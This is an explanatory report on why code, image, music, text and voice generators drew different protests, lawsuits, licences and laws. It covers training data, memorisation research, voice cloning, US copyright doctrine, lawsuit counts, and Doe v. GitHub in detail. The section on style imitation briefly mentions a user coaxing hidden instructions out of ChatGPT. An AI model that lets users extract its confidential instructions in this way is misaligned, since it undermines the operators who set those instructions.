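# Why code, image, music, text and voice generators met different public and legal reactions

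## What do code, image, music, text and voice generators have in common?

Generative AI systems are computer programs that produce new code, images, music, text or speech on request. Developers build them by adjusting a mathematical model using very large collections of existing human work, most of which they took without asking the people who made it. Since about 2022, those people and the companies that own the work have responded with public protest, lawsuits, negotiated licences and demands for new laws. The mix of responses differs greatly between the five fields. Programmers have filed almost no lawsuits, while authors and news publishers have filed many. Some record companies sued AI companies and then signed licences with them. Voice cloning led legislatures to pass new statutes.

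The reactions may have differed because the technologies themselves differ. We can check this by following five ordinary items through them: a function (a short block of code that does one job), a photograph, a pop song, a news article and a recording of someone reading aloud.

### From collection to output

All five kinds of generator are built from files that developers must first collect. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes how developers usually do this. They run automated tools that copy web pages and videos in bulk, download ready-made databases, buy licences, use what their own customers have typed, and in some cases draw on pirate libraries of complete books. News articles typically come from web crawls, code from public sites where programmers share it, photographs from the pages that display them, and songs and recorded readings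 from licensed catalogues or audio found online.

Each field has at least one dataset whose size has been published. For code, one is The Stack v2, which the research collaboration BigCode assembled mainly from a public archive of source code. It holds over 3 billion files in more than 600 programming and markup languages, according to *Cracks in The Stack* (2025). *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) gives the raw size as 67.5 terabytes, which cleaning and filtering reduced to about 3 terabytes.

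In the image field, the non-profit group LAION released the LAION-5B dataset openly so that researchers without private datasets could train large models, according to *LAION-5B* (2022). LAION took image addresses and captions from a crawl of the web, downloaded the images and discarded about 90 per cent, mostly because image and caption did not match well. That left 5.85 billion pairs. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) repeats an estimate that some 700 million of them were duplicates. LAION published only links and captions, so everyone who trains on the set has to download the images again.

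The Pile, a text dataset, combines 22 smaller collections that together contain over 200 million documents. One of them, Books3, consists of 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, has over 250 billion pages. The Copyright Office notes that scraped collections of this kind made up 82 per cent of the training mix for GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI.

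Music developers disclose less about their training data. In *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) cite the music generator MusicGen as an example of good disclosure, because its developers report using about 20,000 hours of licensed music and name the sources. For 43 of the 105 entries in the tutorial's comparison tables, the training data is listed only as undisclosed, in-house or gathered from the web. The developers of Qwen-Music, a recent system, report using more than five million hours of audio but don't say where it came from. Speech researchers often record their own material. Meng, Yang and colleagues tested the voice-cloning system in *DS-TTS* (2025) on VCTK, a collection of recordings of about 110 English speakers reading some 400 sentences each.

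These figures use units that can't be converted into one another (files, captioned pictures, documents, hours and speakers), so they give a sense of scale within each field but can't be used to rank the fields.

Collecting training data makes copies, and preparing and using it makes more. Developers convert formats, strip out menus and buttons, remove duplicates, merge sets, move the result to fast storage and feed it to the model in batches. Every item also has to become numbers, because a model is a mathematical function. Software splits text, including source code, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words with a number for each. For music, MusicGen's encoder cuts a recording into 50 slices a second and describes each slice with four entries from a table of 2,048. That makes 200 tokens a second, or 6,000 for a 30-second clip. Speech goes through similar compression, and a picture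 can become either tokens or a compressed grid of numbers.

Training starts with random settings, called weights, and corrects them as the model makes predictions. For example, given the words "There are few" from a sentence in *Pride and Prejudice*, the model predicts the next word. The training procedure compares the prediction with the actual word, "people", and adjusts the weights slightly to make "people" more likely. It repeats this across the whole dataset.

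Many image generators use a different training method. *Finding DoRI* (2025) describes how developers add random noise to training pictures and adjust the model until it predicts the added noise. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's words. Music and speech generators use one method or the other, and some music systems use both.

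A text or code generator picks a probable next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Ordinary software around the model can filter requests and results. The Copyright Office explained how language models generate text and wrote that "the same general principles" apply to images, video and audio, which is right up to a point.

### Memorisation and style imitation

The fields start to differ in their outputs. The most disputed case is memorisation, meaning a model's ability to reproduce a training work, or a long part of it, nearly exactly. AI companies told the Copyright Office that models contain no copies of their training data, and file sizes partly support this. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, pointed out that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion take up 4 gigabytes, while even the smallest version of its training set takes up around 80,000 gigabytes. The model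 therefore cannot contain all of those pictures, but it can contain some. The Office reasons that when prompting a model with a person's name returns a near-identical copy of a portrait from the training set, the portrait must exist in the weights in some form.

Researchers have measured memorization most thoroughly for text. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, explains that the usual minimum is a match of 50 tokens, about 37 words, because shorter matches can be coincidence. Cooper and colleagues recovered an entire *Harry Potter* novel, nearly word for word, from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial systems and recovered a tenth of a book or less in most experiments, but almost all of it in a few.

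Some high figures deserve less trust. An earlier paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book. But it counted matches as short as five words, and its prompts contained detailed plot summaries that could reveal the wording. Cooper objects that reproducing a phrase like "two cups on the table" proves nothing, especially when a model gets 100 attempts at every passage. But Cooper accepts the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of consecutive words. The dispute matters in practice because prospective plaintiffs had been asking Cooper whether they could cite the paper.

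In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) gave four open models the openings of functions from their training data. To screen out functions that any competent model would write the same way, they compared the completions with those of an earlier or closely related version of each model that had not gone through the same training on that code. The models reproduced between 0.3 and 1.0 per cent of the functions nearly word for word, and another 0.3 to 3.4 per cent as different code that did the same job.

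Image researchers have concentrated on why models copy their training data. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) summarises work that links copying to training set size, model capacity and the number of duplicates, so the 700 million duplicates in LAION-5B are a weakness.

Few music developers measure memorisation, but the developers of the song generator YuE did. In *YuE* (2025), they compared 1,200 generated songs with training songs and found them much less similar than known cover versions are to their originals. Yet other researchers got YuE to replicate songs by giving it the exact lyrics, according to *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026). Scores from a sample of songs are weak evidence of what happens when a user tries to recover one famous song. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) also lists six music systems whose developers looked for copying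 in different ways, so a finding of no copying depends on what each method could detect.

The evidence supports the claim that code, image, music and text generators all reproduce some training works. It does not show which kind does so most readily, because a share of functions, a share of a book and a similarity score for songs cannot be compared directly.

Generators can imitate a creator's style without copying a particular work, and what counts as style depends on the field. In text, it is a novelist's phrasing and pace. In pictures, it is line, colour and habitual subjects, and developers have treated imitating it as sensitive. A user who coaxed hidden instructions out of ChatGPT found what appeared to be an order not to imitate artists whose latest work came after 1912. In music, style can include the singer's sound as well as the writing, and *Ghost in the Encoder* treats artist-level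 imitation and the copying of a song as separate problems. In code, style is naming and layout, which teams often standardise on purpose, and few customers pay for one programmer's style. In speech, imitating someone's style means imitating the person.

### A voice from a short clip

In the other four fields, a creator's problems usually begin with the training data, but in voice they need not. Meng and colleagues define zero-shot voice cloning as producing a chosen person's voice from a single audio sample, with nothing from that speaker in the training data. The model learns how text relates to sound from many other speakers, and the sample provides the traits of the chosen voice. With the system in *ZipVoice* (2025), the user provides a clip, its transcript and a new text. The system estimates how long the new speech should last from the pace of the clip, then generates the speech in the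 same voice.

Turetzky and Adi (2026), in *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?*, analysed hundreds of thousands of outputs from four voice-cloning systems and found that using a different excerpt from the same recording changed both the likeness and the intelligibility. A small program that picked good excerpts cut the rate of wrong words by a third to two fifths, compared with picking at random. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes turning a video generator into a voice cloner with only one extra layer and a fairly short round of further training. The result matched speakers more closely than five dedicated systems did.

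Removing an actor's recordings from every training set would therefore not protect the actor. Anyone with a short clip could still supply the voice.

### Why a program can be tested and a picture cannot

A computer can often check whether a program works by running it. Meeus and colleagues used an AI agent to write ten sets of inputs for each function. The agent ran the original and generated versions on these inputs and compared what they returned, which errors they raised and which files they wrote. It reached a conclusion for about nine functions in ten, taking an average of two minutes for each Python function. Developers can use the same kind of check to correct a code generator many thousands of times without human supervision. The check covers only the cases that a person or program chose to test, and it does not show whether the code will be easy to maintain.

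A request for a picture of a lighthouse at dusk has countless good answers, and no test separates them from the bad ones. The standard automatic score for music compares generated music statistically with real recordings, but Modrzejewski and colleagues report that it agrees only weakly with what listeners prefer. They also warn that a system tuned for automatic evaluation can score well without pleasing anyone. Speech falls somewhere between code and pictures in how easily it can be tested, because software can count wrong words and score the likeness to a speaker.

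### The law a newcomer needs

Most of the lawsuits rest on copyright. It protects original expression, such as the words of an article, the composition of a photograph or the text of a program, but not facts, ideas, methods or style. A rival newspaper may report the same event in its own words, and a programmer may write new code that does what someone else's code does. The owner of a function therefore has a much better case against a near-verbatim copy than against a rewritten version that behaves identically.

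A song normally has two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording. The recording copyright does not cover a new recording that merely imitates the sound. Copyright does not protect a voice itself. Voices are protected mainly by the right of publicity, a person's control over commercial use of their name, face or voice.

Copyright owners hold the exclusive right to copy, adapt, distribute, perform and display their works. A licence lets someone else do one of these things, usually on conditions. Record companies negotiate paid licences. An open-source licence lets the public reuse code for free, often on condition that the author's name and notice stay attached. The first version of The Stack took only code whose licences permit redistribution, and the second lets developers withdraw their code, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025).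 A separate US rule forbids removing authors' names and licence terms in ways that help infringement.

Without a licence, a developer in the United States can still argue fair use, a defence that permits some copying without permission. Contreras (2026), in *AI Copyright Litigation Update*, sets out the four factors that judges weigh:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Judges ask here whether the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original.
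2. The nature of the copied work. Copying a novel or a song is harder to excuse than copying something factual or functional.
3. How much of the work the user took, and how important that part was.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

Under the fourth fair use factor, copyright owners can point to lost sales and licence fees. Some also argue market dilution, meaning that a flood of AI-made works harms the market for human ones even when none is a copy. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) notes that the Copyright Office endorsed that theory while calling it "uncharted territory". Trial judges have disagreed about whether AI training is fair use. The first appeals court to rule on the question decided against the developer of a legal search tool, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*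 reported. In October 2026 the Copyright Alliance (2026), which argues for copyright owners, was still filing briefs on fair use in the New York cases against OpenAI.

Few individual creators can afford such a case. A class action lets a few named plaintiffs sue for everyone in the same position, once a judge certifies that the claims belong together. The defendant's risk then grows with every work in the class, because US law allows statutory damages, which are set per infringed work and don't require owners to prove a loss.

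A lawsuit can challenge how a model was trained or what it produces. A claim about training concerns the copies that developers made while collecting and processing works, and the owner can bring it even if the finished model never reproduces any of the work. A claim about outputs requires a particular result to be substantially similar to protected expression. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that courts in different parts of the United States test that similarity differently. In the Copyright Office's view, copying a model's weights infringes only if they retain substantial protected expression from the work in question, which is why lawyers care so much about memorisation. Imitating a style is not enough to support a claim about outputs, but it can still matter in a training case through an argument about market dilution.

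### How far the similarity holds

Code, image, music, text and voice generators are broadly similar in the facts that a claim about training depends on. Developers copy functions, photographs, songs and articles in much the same way, so a programmer starts with roughly the same complaint as a novelist, subject to what the code's licence allows. If programmers sue far less, the copying cannot be the reason. The generators have much less in common in their outputs. They differ in memorisation, in the value of a personal style and in how easily a buyer can check the product, all of which could affect who feels harmed and who can prove it. The similarity is weakest for voice, because the person whose voice is generated may have contributed nothing to the training set and so may have no training claim.

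## How differently did each field react?

The copying was similar across the fields, but the reactions differed. The table shows four kinds of reaction in each field. Its lawsuit column counts US copyright suits filed up to 5 December 2025; many more have followed.

| Field | Protest | US copyright suits | Contracts and licences | New laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Small: in 2022 a software-freedom charity urged projects to leave GitHub, the main site for sharing code | 1 | Open-source licences already permit reuse on conditions | None specific to code |
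| Images | Early and loud: artists filled the portfolio site ArtStation with anti-AI pictures in December 2022 | 8, including film studios' suits | Some photo agencies license their archives | Laws on sexual deepfakes, which protect the people shown and not the artists |
| Music | Large: over 1,000 British musicians released a silent album in 2025 | 7 | Universal and Warner settled some of their suits, and Universal licensed its catalogue | None for songs, though voice laws help singers |
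| Text | Large: authors have signed open letters since 2023 | 42 | Many news publishers sell access to their articles | None specific to text |
| Voice | Large: actors' unions campaigned and went on strike | 2 | Union contracts require consent for digital replicas | Statutes on digital replicas, such as Tennessee's of 2024 |

Nobody keeps a register of protests as they do of lawsuits, so the protest column is based on prominent examples and can only distinguish small protests from large ones. The last column leaves out general rules, such as the EU's requirement that developers summarise their training data, because they apply equally to every field.

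The lawsuit column leaves out five suits over video, which is not one of the five fields.

### Counting the lawsuits

ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that tracks copyright suits against AI companies, counted 128 in the United States on 19 July 2026. An older master list on the site is more useful for comparing fields, because it describes the plaintiffs, work, model and laws involved in each of the first 65 suits. The site tags 48 of these with a type of work, such as "books" or "photographs", and the descriptions make the type clear for the other 17. The 65 suits divide by type of work as follows.

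| Plaintiffs' work | Suits to 5 December 2025 | First suit |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 24 | June 2023 |
| News | 13 | December 2023 |
| Other text | 5 | May 2020 |
| Images and film | 8 | January 2023 |
| Music | 7 | October 2023 |
| Video | 5 | August 2024 |
| Voice | 2 | May 2024 |
| Code | 1 | November 2022 |

Text accounts for almost two thirds of the total, and books alone for more than a third. The 2020 suit is the Thomson Reuters case over a legal search tool, which is not a generator. Without it, the oldest suit on the list is over code.

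In *Doe v. GitHub*, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI. They filed ten weeks before the first visual artists did and almost eight months before the first novelists. Programmers were therefore quick to notice the copying and find lawyers, but hardly any other programmers sued afterwards.

None of the other 64 entries concerns source code, so the count of one is correct. It may even be too high, because the programmers did not claim copyright infringement as such. They complained that the defendants had removed authors' names and licence terms, broken open-source licences and competed unfairly. A judge dismissed most of these claims, and the programmers appealed. If we counted only suits with an infringement claim, code would have none, but we would also lose a few suits in other fields, including one of the two over voice.

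Sorting the suits by the plaintiffs' work can also place a case against a text generator under music. The first music suit, filed in October 2023, came from music publishers who objected to song lyrics in Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Sorting by type of generator would move that case to text and leave only six suits against music generators.

### What the count overstates

The site counts every filing separately, even after a judge has merged several into one case. For example, four of the authors' suits against Meta are now a single case, as are three against Apple. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a larger merger, in which a dozen suits against OpenAI went to one judge in Manhattan in April 2025.

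One way to correct for this is to count the companies sued instead of the suits. The 24 book suits name ten main defendants: Anthropic, Apple, Bloomberg, Databricks, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Salesforce and Snowflake. The seven music suits name three, and the one code suit names a single group of connected companies. This lowers the ratio of books to code from 24:1 to about 10:1, which is still large.

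A few law firms also file many of the suits. The Joseph Saveri Law Firm, which represents the GitHub programmers in the only code case, appears in 12 of the 65. It went on to represent book authors in eight suits, visual artists in two and writers of shorter texts in one.

Rothwell Figg, another law firm, filed six of the 13 news suits. ChatGPT Is Eating the World noted at the time that four of them came within eight days. Once a firm has written one complaint against an AI company, the next costs it much less, so a burst of filings may reflect lower legal costs more than any new anger among clients.

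Some plaintiffs have also sued more than one company. Ted Entertainment, which makes YouTube videos, has sued Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Snap. The July 2026 map *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos*, from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, shows all seven suits.

The map also includes eight disputes that are not between a creator and an AI developer. A pension fund is suing Adobe, and two other suits name the chief executives of Adobe and Microsoft. Three more are against the pirate libraries Anna's Archive and WeLib. A musicians' union is suing Warner Music Group, and Google is suing a company that scrapes its search results. Without these eight, the July total would be 120, but the basic contrast would stay the same because none of them concerns code.

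### What the count misses

Other features of the list make the numbers too low. One suit can represent many people. Bryant (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft Sued for Mass Copyright Infringement by News Publisher Coalition* that a coalition of publishers sued OpenAI and Microsoft in June 2026. Copyhype (2026), a copyright law blog, put the number of local newspapers behind the suit at nearly 400. The suit adds one to the total, the same as a suit by a single musician.

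Class actions have the same effect on a larger scale. The site marks 22 of the 24 book suits as class actions, proposed or certified, and none of the 13 news suits. Most authors take part through a class, if at all, while publishers usually sue in their own names, so comparing the raw counts for books and news is rather unreliable. The suit in which a certified class of authors reached a $1.5 billion settlement with Anthropic in 2025 counts as one suit on the list.

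A list of copyright suits also leaves out people who sue under other laws. *Creative & media*, from the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, reported in November 2026 that the country group The Chicks and 15 others had joined the singer Jason Isbell's class action against the music generator Suno. Their complaint makes no copyright claim and relies instead on the right of publicity and an Illinois law on biometric data, such as voiceprints. The omission probably matters most for voice, where copyright offers the least protection. Even the two voice suits on the master list rely heavily on state law.

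Filing a lawsuit also doesn't establish who is right. By mid-February 2026, the site had counted 107 copyright suits against AI companies worldwide, but only seven court decisions on AI training.

### What has changed since December 2025

The number of suits nearly doubled in the seven months after the master list ends. The total was 65 on 5 December 2025 and 90 on 10 March 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Latest U.S. Map of Copyright Suits v. AI companies* (2026). In February the site expected the total to pass 100 by the end of the year, but the total reached 128 in July.

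Nobody appears to have published a full count since July, but the Copyright Alliance reports new cases each month. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026* (Copyright Alliance, 2026) lists six new suits, and *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) mentions eight more. Adding these to the July figure gives 142, which excludes any suits from late July, September or October. This is a rough minimum, as the two organisations may not use the same definition.

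The mix has also changed, most clearly in music. Music companies brought four of the six August suits. Round Hill Music sued Suno and Anthropic on the same day, Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music jointly sued Anthropic, and Gerencia 360 Music, an independent company, sued Suno. Fortune (2026) counted five music suits against Anthropic by the start of September, three of them from one law firm. The publishers in the second of the five suits want more than $3 billion for over 20,000 works, while their first suit covered about 500 songs.

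In late November, AIAIAI.FYI, relying on the tracker's figures, put the number of music copyright suits against Suno at nine. Including those and the three against its rival Udio on the master list, there were at least 17 suits over music, up from seven a year earlier. Some large companies settled while others, sometimes including other arms of the same corporate groups, went on suing, so the usual description of music as the field that chose licences over lawsuits is too simple.

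Poseidon Wave Music and the licensing platform Jamendo dropped their new suits against Suno in August, within about three months of filing them. The tracker's totals include dropped suits, so they exceed the number still active.

The number of video suits has also grown, mainly through Ted Entertainment's series and several suits against the video generator Runway. Text still has the most cases, with new ones from CNN and from the publishers Elsevier and Hachette. *Doe v. GitHub* is still the only case on the July map that is recognisably about source code, and none of the six August suits was about code. Most of the cases on the map have no description, so a broader complaint could include a code claim, but a second case like *Doe v. GitHub* would be hard to miss.

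In late February 2026 the tracker listed 85 suits in the United States and 27 in other countries. The foreign cases on the master list include a Canadian newspaper's suit against OpenAI, a German music society's suits against OpenAI and Suno, and Getty Images' suit against Stability AI in London. The plaintiffs in these cases are the same kinds of rights holders as in the American ones.

### Licences, laws and the limits of a lawsuit count

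Lawsuits and licences often go together, and sometimes one company pursues both. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, keeps a running list, *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, of news publishers that are suing AI companies and those that are signing deals with them (Tobitt, 2026). Both groups were still growing in November 2026.

In music, a lawsuit can end in a licensing deal. Universal Music Group sued Udio in 2024 and settled in October 2025. According to Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from October 2025* (2025), Udio paid compensation and licensed Universal's recordings and compositions, and the two companies planned a subscription service for 2026. Artists would reportedly have to opt in. Warner Music settled with both Udio and Suno.

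This makes it hard to treat lawsuits and deals as opposites. A company with a large catalogue can sue as a way to negotiate a price, so a high number of suits in a field may partly reflect how much its rights holders have to sell. Open-source programmers have mostly given permission in advance, on conditions, so they have no comparable price to negotiate. The blank for paid licences in code in the table therefore doesn't mean that negotiations failed.

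New statutes are even more concentrated in one field than lawsuits are. Voice has only two suits on the master list but has the clearest set of laws written for it, while text has 42 suits and no statute of its own. Voice would rank near the bottom by lawsuits, next to code, but first by legislation, where code would still be last. Code is the only field that ranks low on lawsuits, laws and protest alike, so any explanation of the differences has to account for it.

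Organised groups also take part without suing. Hendrix reported that on 6 November 2026 the judge in the merged case against OpenAI approved 56 briefs from outsiders. The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade body, filed one of the briefs supporting the plaintiffs. Briefs like these show which interests have an organisation that can pay for lawyers, not how many people object.

These lawsuit counts are good evidence of what owners have done, but weak evidence of how programmers, illustrators or musicians feel about AI. To sue over copying, a person generally has to own the work, and in the United States must usually have registered it. Someone whose employer owns their code or drawings may be just as angry as a novelist who sues, yet never appear in these figures. A publisher may also sue over books whose authors don't much mind the copying.

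## Why did programmers file almost no lawsuits?

Programmers did file one suit, *Doe v. GitHub*, in November 2022. Most of it has failed, partly on a point of law that matters to every field, and a small part is still before a trial judge in California.

### A complaint about missing names

GitHub and OpenAI developed Copilot, a subscription service that suggests blocks of code as a programmer types. According to the complaint, as summarised in the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), the companies trained it on billions of lines of public code, including every public project on GitHub. Much of that code carries an open-source licence that requires attribution. The plaintiffs said that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without the author's name, the copyright notice or the licence text.

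US law calls these details copyright management information. Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids intentionally removing or altering them, or distributing copies knowing that someone else has done so. A programmer who copies a colleague's function, deletes the comment that names the author, and publishes the rest has removed copyright management information.

The plaintiffs relied on section 1202 instead of claiming infringement, as the digital-rights group EFF (2025) pointed out. The section was attractive because most courts let copyright owners sue under it without first registering their work, which few open-source programmers do. It also provides damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation without proof of loss. In the first complaint, the plaintiffs assumed three violations for each of Copilot's 1.2 million users and calculated damages of at least $9 billion.

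### How the case shrank

Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* describes the May 2023 ruling by the trial judge, Jon Tigar, as mixed. The plaintiffs could not seek money for past harm because they had not identified any case where Copilot reproduced their own code. They could still seek an order against future copying, because the risk of it was substantial. Tigar let the main section 1202 claims and the contract claims continue. He dismissed the rest, including fraud, negligence and unfair competition, mostly with permission to amend them.

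The plaintiffs then looked for examples of Copilot reproducing their code by typing in the openings of their own files. When one plaintiff entered the first few lines of a function, Copilot produced the rest with only cosmetic differences. The companies objected that people who prompt a tool with their own code have manufactured their own injury. Tigar disagreed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), and let the three plaintiffs who had found examples seek damages, but not the two who had found none.

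WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, concludes from that order that plaintiffs in this position must allege more than a possibility that the tool will output their work. The programmers faced that burden because they chose to bring a claim about outputs rather than training.

The examples also weakened the plaintiffs' case somewhat. Tigar held that section 1202 applies only to identical copies, and the plaintiffs' closest examples were "nearly identical". They conceded in their complaint that Copilot produced modified versions more often than verbatim ones.

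The plaintiffs tried again with two new arguments. Since July 2022 GitHub had offered users an optional filter that compares about 150 characters of code with public projects and hides suggestions that match. The plaintiffs took this as proof that Copilot could emit exact copies. They also cited research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who found that larger models memorise more. Tigar rejected both arguments in June, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024). He reasoned that the filter didn't make Copilot any more likely to copy a particular person's work, and that Carlini's team had reported that Copilot rarely emitted memorised code in ordinary use. He dismissed the section 1202 claim for good. In September he allowed an immediate appeal on whether the copies had to be identical, according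 to Sinatra's *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* (2024).

Other programmers didn't sue even while this case was partly succeeding, so its later setbacks don't explain why they stayed away. The programmers' main claims were alive from May 2023 until January 2024, which gave others eight months to file a similar complaint. The first novelists sued during that time, in June 2023.

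### Why Copilot does not "remove or alter" anything

In their opening brief, *Doe 1 Appellant Brief April 9 2025* (2025), the programmers argued that section 1202 does not require an identical copy, based on its text, context and purpose. At the hearing in February 2026, the judges seemed more worried about whether anyone had suffered harm. Courthouse News quoted Judge Eric Miller asking for a realistic possibility that Copilot would reproduce the plaintiffs' work without attribution.

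On 16 September 2026 Miller, writing for the three judges, accepted that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged such a risk, but they lost because of the words "remove or alter". To remove a notice, someone must have a copy that carries it. The plaintiffs themselves said that Copilot predicts the most likely continuation of what the user has typed, so the judges reasoned that it creates a new work that never had a notice. Similarly, a student who writes out a poem from memory without the poet's name has not removed the name, even if every word is right, whereas a student who photocopies the poem and cuts off the name has.

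CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) quotes the test, which requires plaintiffs to allege removal or alteration of a notice "from copies of existing protected works". CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, filed a brief supporting the defendants but accepts that the ruling has limits. A strong similarity between two works can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice. The reasoning is least convincing when an output matches the original exactly, since few people would call that a new work. The natural claim against an exact copy is copyright infringement, which these plaintiffs had not alleged.

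The programmers had a better argument about an earlier stage. Developers clean code before they train on it, and the cleaning could involve deleting notices from real copies. At the hearing, the programmers' lawyer, Jesse Panuccio, said that the companies had copied the code, stripped the information out, and then trained their programs to ignore or remove it. The judges refused to consider this argument because a party forfeits an argument that it fails to raise in time, and the complaint described notices missing from Copilot's suggestions. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the judges held that the programmers had not given enough notice of a theory about inputs. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*, quotes the opinion as saying that the "complaint is not about training."

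The Ninth Circuit therefore left open whether developers violate section 1202 by stripping notices from training data, so a plaintiff in another case could still argue that they do.

Two contract claims remain before Tigar. The first is that all the defendants breached six open-source licences (MIT, BSD, Apache and three GNU licences). The second, against GitHub alone, is that it sold licensed code. OpenAI had argued that the attribution terms are conditions of the permission to use the code, so ignoring them infringes copyright but does not breach a contract. Tigar thought OpenAI was probably right about the terms, but he held that a copyright owner may sue for either infringement or breach of contract.

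He also struck out the requests for punitive damages and for the companies' profits. The plaintiffs' original theory put damages at $9 billion, but they now have to show how much a missing notice cost people who were giving their code away.

One day after the ruling, Anthropic cited it in the music publishers' suit over song lyrics to support throwing out the publishers' claim under the 1998 act, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

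### Permission given in advance

Programmers' weak claim to damages suggests one likely reason they filed almost no lawsuits. Someone who publishes code under an open-source licence has already agreed to let others copy it, change it and sell products that contain it. A programmer can therefore usually complain only about not being credited, which is a smaller grievance than a novelist's complaint that someone used their book without permission.

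The strength of a programmer's grievance depends on the licence. The MIT licence allows almost anything as long as the notice stays. The GNU General Public License requires anyone who distributes a modified version to offer it on the same terms, so that shared code stays shared. A programmer who chose it may care less about a missing name than about a company using the code in a closed product and charging for access, which Section 1202 doesn't address.

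The licences do not rule out a copyright suit. In 2008 a federal appeals court held, in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, that a user who ignores the conditions of an open-source licence can be liable for infringement. Tigar relied on the same case in explaining the difference between conditions and promises. A programmer who had registered some code could therefore have sued for infringement much as the novelists did, and then argued about fair use, but no one appears to have tried.

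Open-source licences therefore explain the lack of lawsuits mostly through money and authors' attitudes. They leave owners the right to sue, but remove the usual measure of loss, which is the fee the owner would have charged. A law firm that works for a share of the winnings has little reason to take such a case unless a statute sets the damages, as section 1202 seemed to do. The licences also appeal to people who like seeing others reuse their work, and who may not regard a machine learning from it as a wrong. The effect of these attitudes is harder to test, because nobody has counted how many open-source authors feel that way.

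### Code that belongs to an employer

Most professional programmers don't own the code they write. Under US law the employer counts as the author of work that employees do as part of their jobs, so a salaried programmer whose code went into a training set normally has no copyright to sue over.

*Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how this affects people's attitudes. In interviews of about an hour each, the researchers asked 20 creative workers (seven artists or designers, six writers and seven developers) about consent, credit and compensation when companies train AI on someone's work. They recruited participants through personal contacts and the freelancing site Fiverr.

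Almost all the participants wanted companies to ask for consent. Those who thought it unnecessary all said that their employer owned what they made at work. One software engineer said the company had paid for code written on the job, so "it's their code". Kyi and colleagues don't report how many people took this view.

Another engineer said, more sourly, that the company owned its staff and they could hardly refuse. Such resignation differs from not minding, but it would still keep someone out of court. A third thought any credit should go to the company. All 20 wanted compensation, though many of the employees said their salary covered it while they stayed in the job.

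Participants were also more willing to accept training on work they had done for an employer than on personal projects. They were often not very attached to the work they did for employers. One product designer described feeling detached from work made purely for customers. Another said that training on designs made for an employer was not a great concern, but that it would be infuriating if someone profited from a personal project.

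Both of those speakers were designers. Kyi and colleagues do not quote a developer on the point, so the study offers only indirect evidence of how programmers feel about their own projects. The sample also cannot separate the effect of being a programmer from that of having a salary, because all seven developers worked for companies while most of the writers were freelancers. The employed designers sounded much like the employed engineers, which suggests that the salary matters more.

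If that is right, employment explains why people who write code at work haven't sued, but it does little to explain why so few open-source authors have. Many open-source projects are personal projects, the kind that participants wanted to protect. The only suit, *Doe v. GitHub*, came from programmers who had published their own code under their own copyright, so employment did not prevent them from suing.

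Employers have had little reason to sue either. Copilot's developers trained it on public repositories, and companies usually keep the code behind their products private. A bank cannot complain that Copilot learned from payment software the bank kept private. When a company does publish code, it usually does so under an open-source licence, for its own reasons.

One engineer in the study was comfortable with training because the tools were still weak, but expected to become much more reluctant to consent if they came to threaten future jobs. Kyi and colleagues reported that the programmers were worried but had not yet felt the impact that some freelancers had, so the programmers' calm may not have lasted.

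### What copyright protects in a program

Programmers have less protection than novelists because copyright doesn't cover what a program does. The leading case is *Google v. Oracle*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2021 after more than a decade of litigation. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of Java, a programming language that Oracle owned, so that programmers could write Android apps with commands they already knew. The Court ruled 6–2 that this was fair use.

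The justices assumed, without deciding, that copyright covered those lines. Google had copied declarations, which name a task and specify how a programmer calls it, and had written its own code to carry out the tasks. The majority described the declarations as further from the core of copyright than the code that carries out the tasks.

That distinction limits how much the case helps AI companies. Developers train code generators on whole files, including the code that carries out a program's tasks, and a model that reproduces twenty lines of that code has copied something nearer the core of what copyright protects. Still, the decision was a recent reminder to any programmer thinking of suing in 2022 that a fair use defence can succeed on code even when the copying is deliberate and commercial.

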